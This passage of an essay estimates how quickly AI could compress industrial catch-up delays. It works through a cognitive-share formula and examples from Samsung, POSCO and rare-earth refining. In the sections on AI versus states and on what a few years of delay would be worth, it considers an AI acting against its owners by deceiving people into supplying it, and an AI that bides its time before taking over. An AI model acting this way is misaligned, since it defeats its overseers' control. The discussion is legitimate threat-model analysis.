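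Current solar farms have a payback time of around a year. Binder's panels need to last only one year instead of 25, so they use far less material. A version that stores power and sends it 1,000 km has a payback time of 10.4 days. The formula gives a doubling time of about seven days, or 16 days including the energy and time needed to build the factories. Binder assumes plenty of robot labour and decades of engineering advances. He says robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

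These calculations leave out most of what delayed latecomers. The tables list what an industry buys, but an industry does not buy most of its know-how. The Soviet memory factory at Yerevan, for example, made very little despite its Japanese equipment. Binder assumes an AI that can already do any job a person can, so the growth he calculates begins after most of the learning is over. He treats the spread of the technology as a delay of perhaps a few years, which is consistent with the faster catch-up programmes. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

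*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It recommends defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long the work would take. Epoch could name only one person who had done this publicly, Binder.

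Epoch cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to answer the objection that such estimates never work. In 1903 he showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. He was right about what was possible, but his calculation didn't show how long it would take, which is what people disagree about with AI.

### A formula for the new delay

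A simple formula shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose catching up in an industry takes *D* years, a share *c* of this delay is cognitive, or spent on learning, and AI does that part *s* times faster. The new delay is:

*D*(1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

If the delay is 10 years (*D* = 10), 40% of it is cognitive (*c* = 0.4), and that part becomes 10 times faster (*s* = 10), the cognitive part shrinks from four years to 0.4. The other six years don't change, so the total is 6.4 years. However large *s* becomes, the total never falls below six years.

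| Cognitive share, *c* | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2 years | 8.0 years | 8 years |
| 0.4 | 6.4 years | 6.0 years | 6 years |
| 0.6 | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |

The share *c* matters much more than the AI's speed. At *c* = 0.4, making the AI ten times faster again saves about four months, while raising *c* to 0.6 saves nearly two years.

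Nobody has measured *c* for a national programme. Mansfield's cost figures for Japanese and American firms give a rough range, from about 20 per cent for research and specifications alone to about 60 per cent with prototypes and manufacturing start-up included. If time divided in the same proportions as cost, an *s* of 10 would cut a ten-year delay to between 4.6 and 8.2 years. *c* could be higher for a state, because a newcomer probably has more to learn than firms that already know their industry.

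### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the parts of a delay follow one another, but they often overlap. POSCO, for example, would have gained nothing from faster learning while it was waiting for money. So *c* should include only learning that the rest of the project had to wait for.

AI may also shorten the physical part, as Samsung did by having its first memory factory built day and night. Suppose 40 per cent of a ten-year delay is cognitive and AI makes it ten times faster, 40 per cent is physical and goes three times faster, and the remaining 20 per cent, spent waiting for permission and finance, doesn't change:

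10 × (0.4/10 + 0.4/3 + 0.2) ≈ 3.7 years

Two of those 3.7 years are institutional delay, which AI could shorten or lengthen. Lenders might be more willing to finance a project that AI had planned, or regulators might take longer to review one they did not understand.

The value of *s* can also be less than one. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write software, describes an agent working on a project where one component relied on a rule that appeared in neither the instructions nor the code. The agent had no sign that anything was missing, so it did not look, and it confidently submitted well-structured code that failed every test. Some of Collins's physicists had the same problem. Software tests usually take minutes to run, but a similar mistake in a jet engine might not show up for months. If an AI took twice as long as people over the cognitive part, a ten-year delay with *c*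 at 0.4 would grow to 14 years.

### How an AI differs from a state

Governments had workers, land and the legal right to sign contracts, and foreign companies were often willing to sell to them. An AI has none of these by itself. But an AI working for a government or a large company can use its owner's factories, staff and contracts, so the history of states is a reasonable starting point for that case.

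An AI acting against its owners' wishes would be much worse off. It would have to rent what it needed, or persuade or deceive people into providing it, and people could cut off its supplies once they noticed. It might still employ people, including some who did not know they were working for an AI. Like Samsung's founder, it would not need to know how to run a chip factory if it could hire experienced engineers. But large plants are hard to hide, so it could conceal a small laboratory more easily than a steelworks.

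An AI's greatest advantage over a state is that it can copy a skill. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people pass on tacit skill only through the expert's direct involvement, so the expert's time limits how fast it spreads. If one AI system learned to run a blast furnace, its owner could immediately put copies in charge of a thousand other furnaces. Copying would not shorten the learning at the first furnace, and each of the others would have its own quirks, but it would save most of the training that latecomers had to repeat.

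Many copies of an AI can also work in parallel. Samsung investigated about five possible causes of a fault at once, whereas copies of an AI could investigate hundreds if they had the equipment. But the copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same undocumented rule.

Smith suggests a way for AI to learn what workers have never written down. His example is refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese firms have had four decades to accumulate small tricks for doing this. American refiners could fit their staff with smart glasses and gloves and their plants with sensors. AI would study the recordings, suggest many small changes and quickly drop those that failed. Smith thinks this could help lagging firms catch up much faster.

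Recording a firm's best workers is still only a proposal, and a newcomer with no plant has nothing to record. It could also weaken the leader's protection, because it turns part of the workers' tacit knowledge into codified knowledge, which spies can steal.

### Copying and inventing

Most latecomers knew the technology they wanted could work because someone else had already built it. Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble products atom by atom), so an AI that tried to build it would have no example to study and nobody with experience to hire as a teacher.

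At Mansfield's average ratio of imitation time to innovation time, something that takes ten years to copy would take about 14 to invent. But he studied products that firms had already managed to make, so his ratio doesn't apply to a technology that may turn out to be impossible. The catch-up record therefore can't support AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction, which Epoch AI quotes, that AI will develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of a rapid takeoff. It can't refute the prediction either, because none of the latecomers had nearly as much intellectual labour as AI would supply in such a takeoff.

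The comparison with industrial catch-up is closer for dangers that already exist. An AI that helped a state or a terrorist group build a known weapon would be copying, and could draw on decades of published science.

### What a few years would be worth

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

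In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

If the 2027 forecast is right and industry then takes another two, five or ten years to follow, large physical changes would begin in 2029, 2032 or 2037. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. By that standard, even a ten-year delay would be too short. The project also wants to slow the research itself, whereas if tacit knowledge were the only barrier, AI would keep improving and might shorten the rest of the delay.

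Two years would give governments time to test existing systems and pass emergency rules, but probably not to set up a regulator and train its staff. Five years would allow more, though Europe's aviation regulator had spent four years reviewing the C919, a conventional airliner, without approving it. AI safety research could advance a long way in ten years, especially with AI's help, if somebody paid for it and companies used the results.

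The delay would protect people only from dangers that need new factories or equipment, so it would not protect them from hacking, for example. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release because of its hacking abilities.

A delay that is longer for some countries than for others could be dangerous. Binder points out that if an automated economy doubles its output every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the production. A five-year lead would give it 32 times the production. The slow start he expects would reduce these figures, but a country that feared falling behind would still have a reason to cut safety testing short.

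Tacit knowledge might also restrain an AI that wanted to take over. It would need electricity and replacement chips, and as long as only people knew how to run the power stations and chip factories, it would have to keep those people at work. This would give it a reason to wait, or to cooperate, until robots had learned to do those jobs. People could use that time to find out what the AI wanted, but only if they suspected it was waiting.
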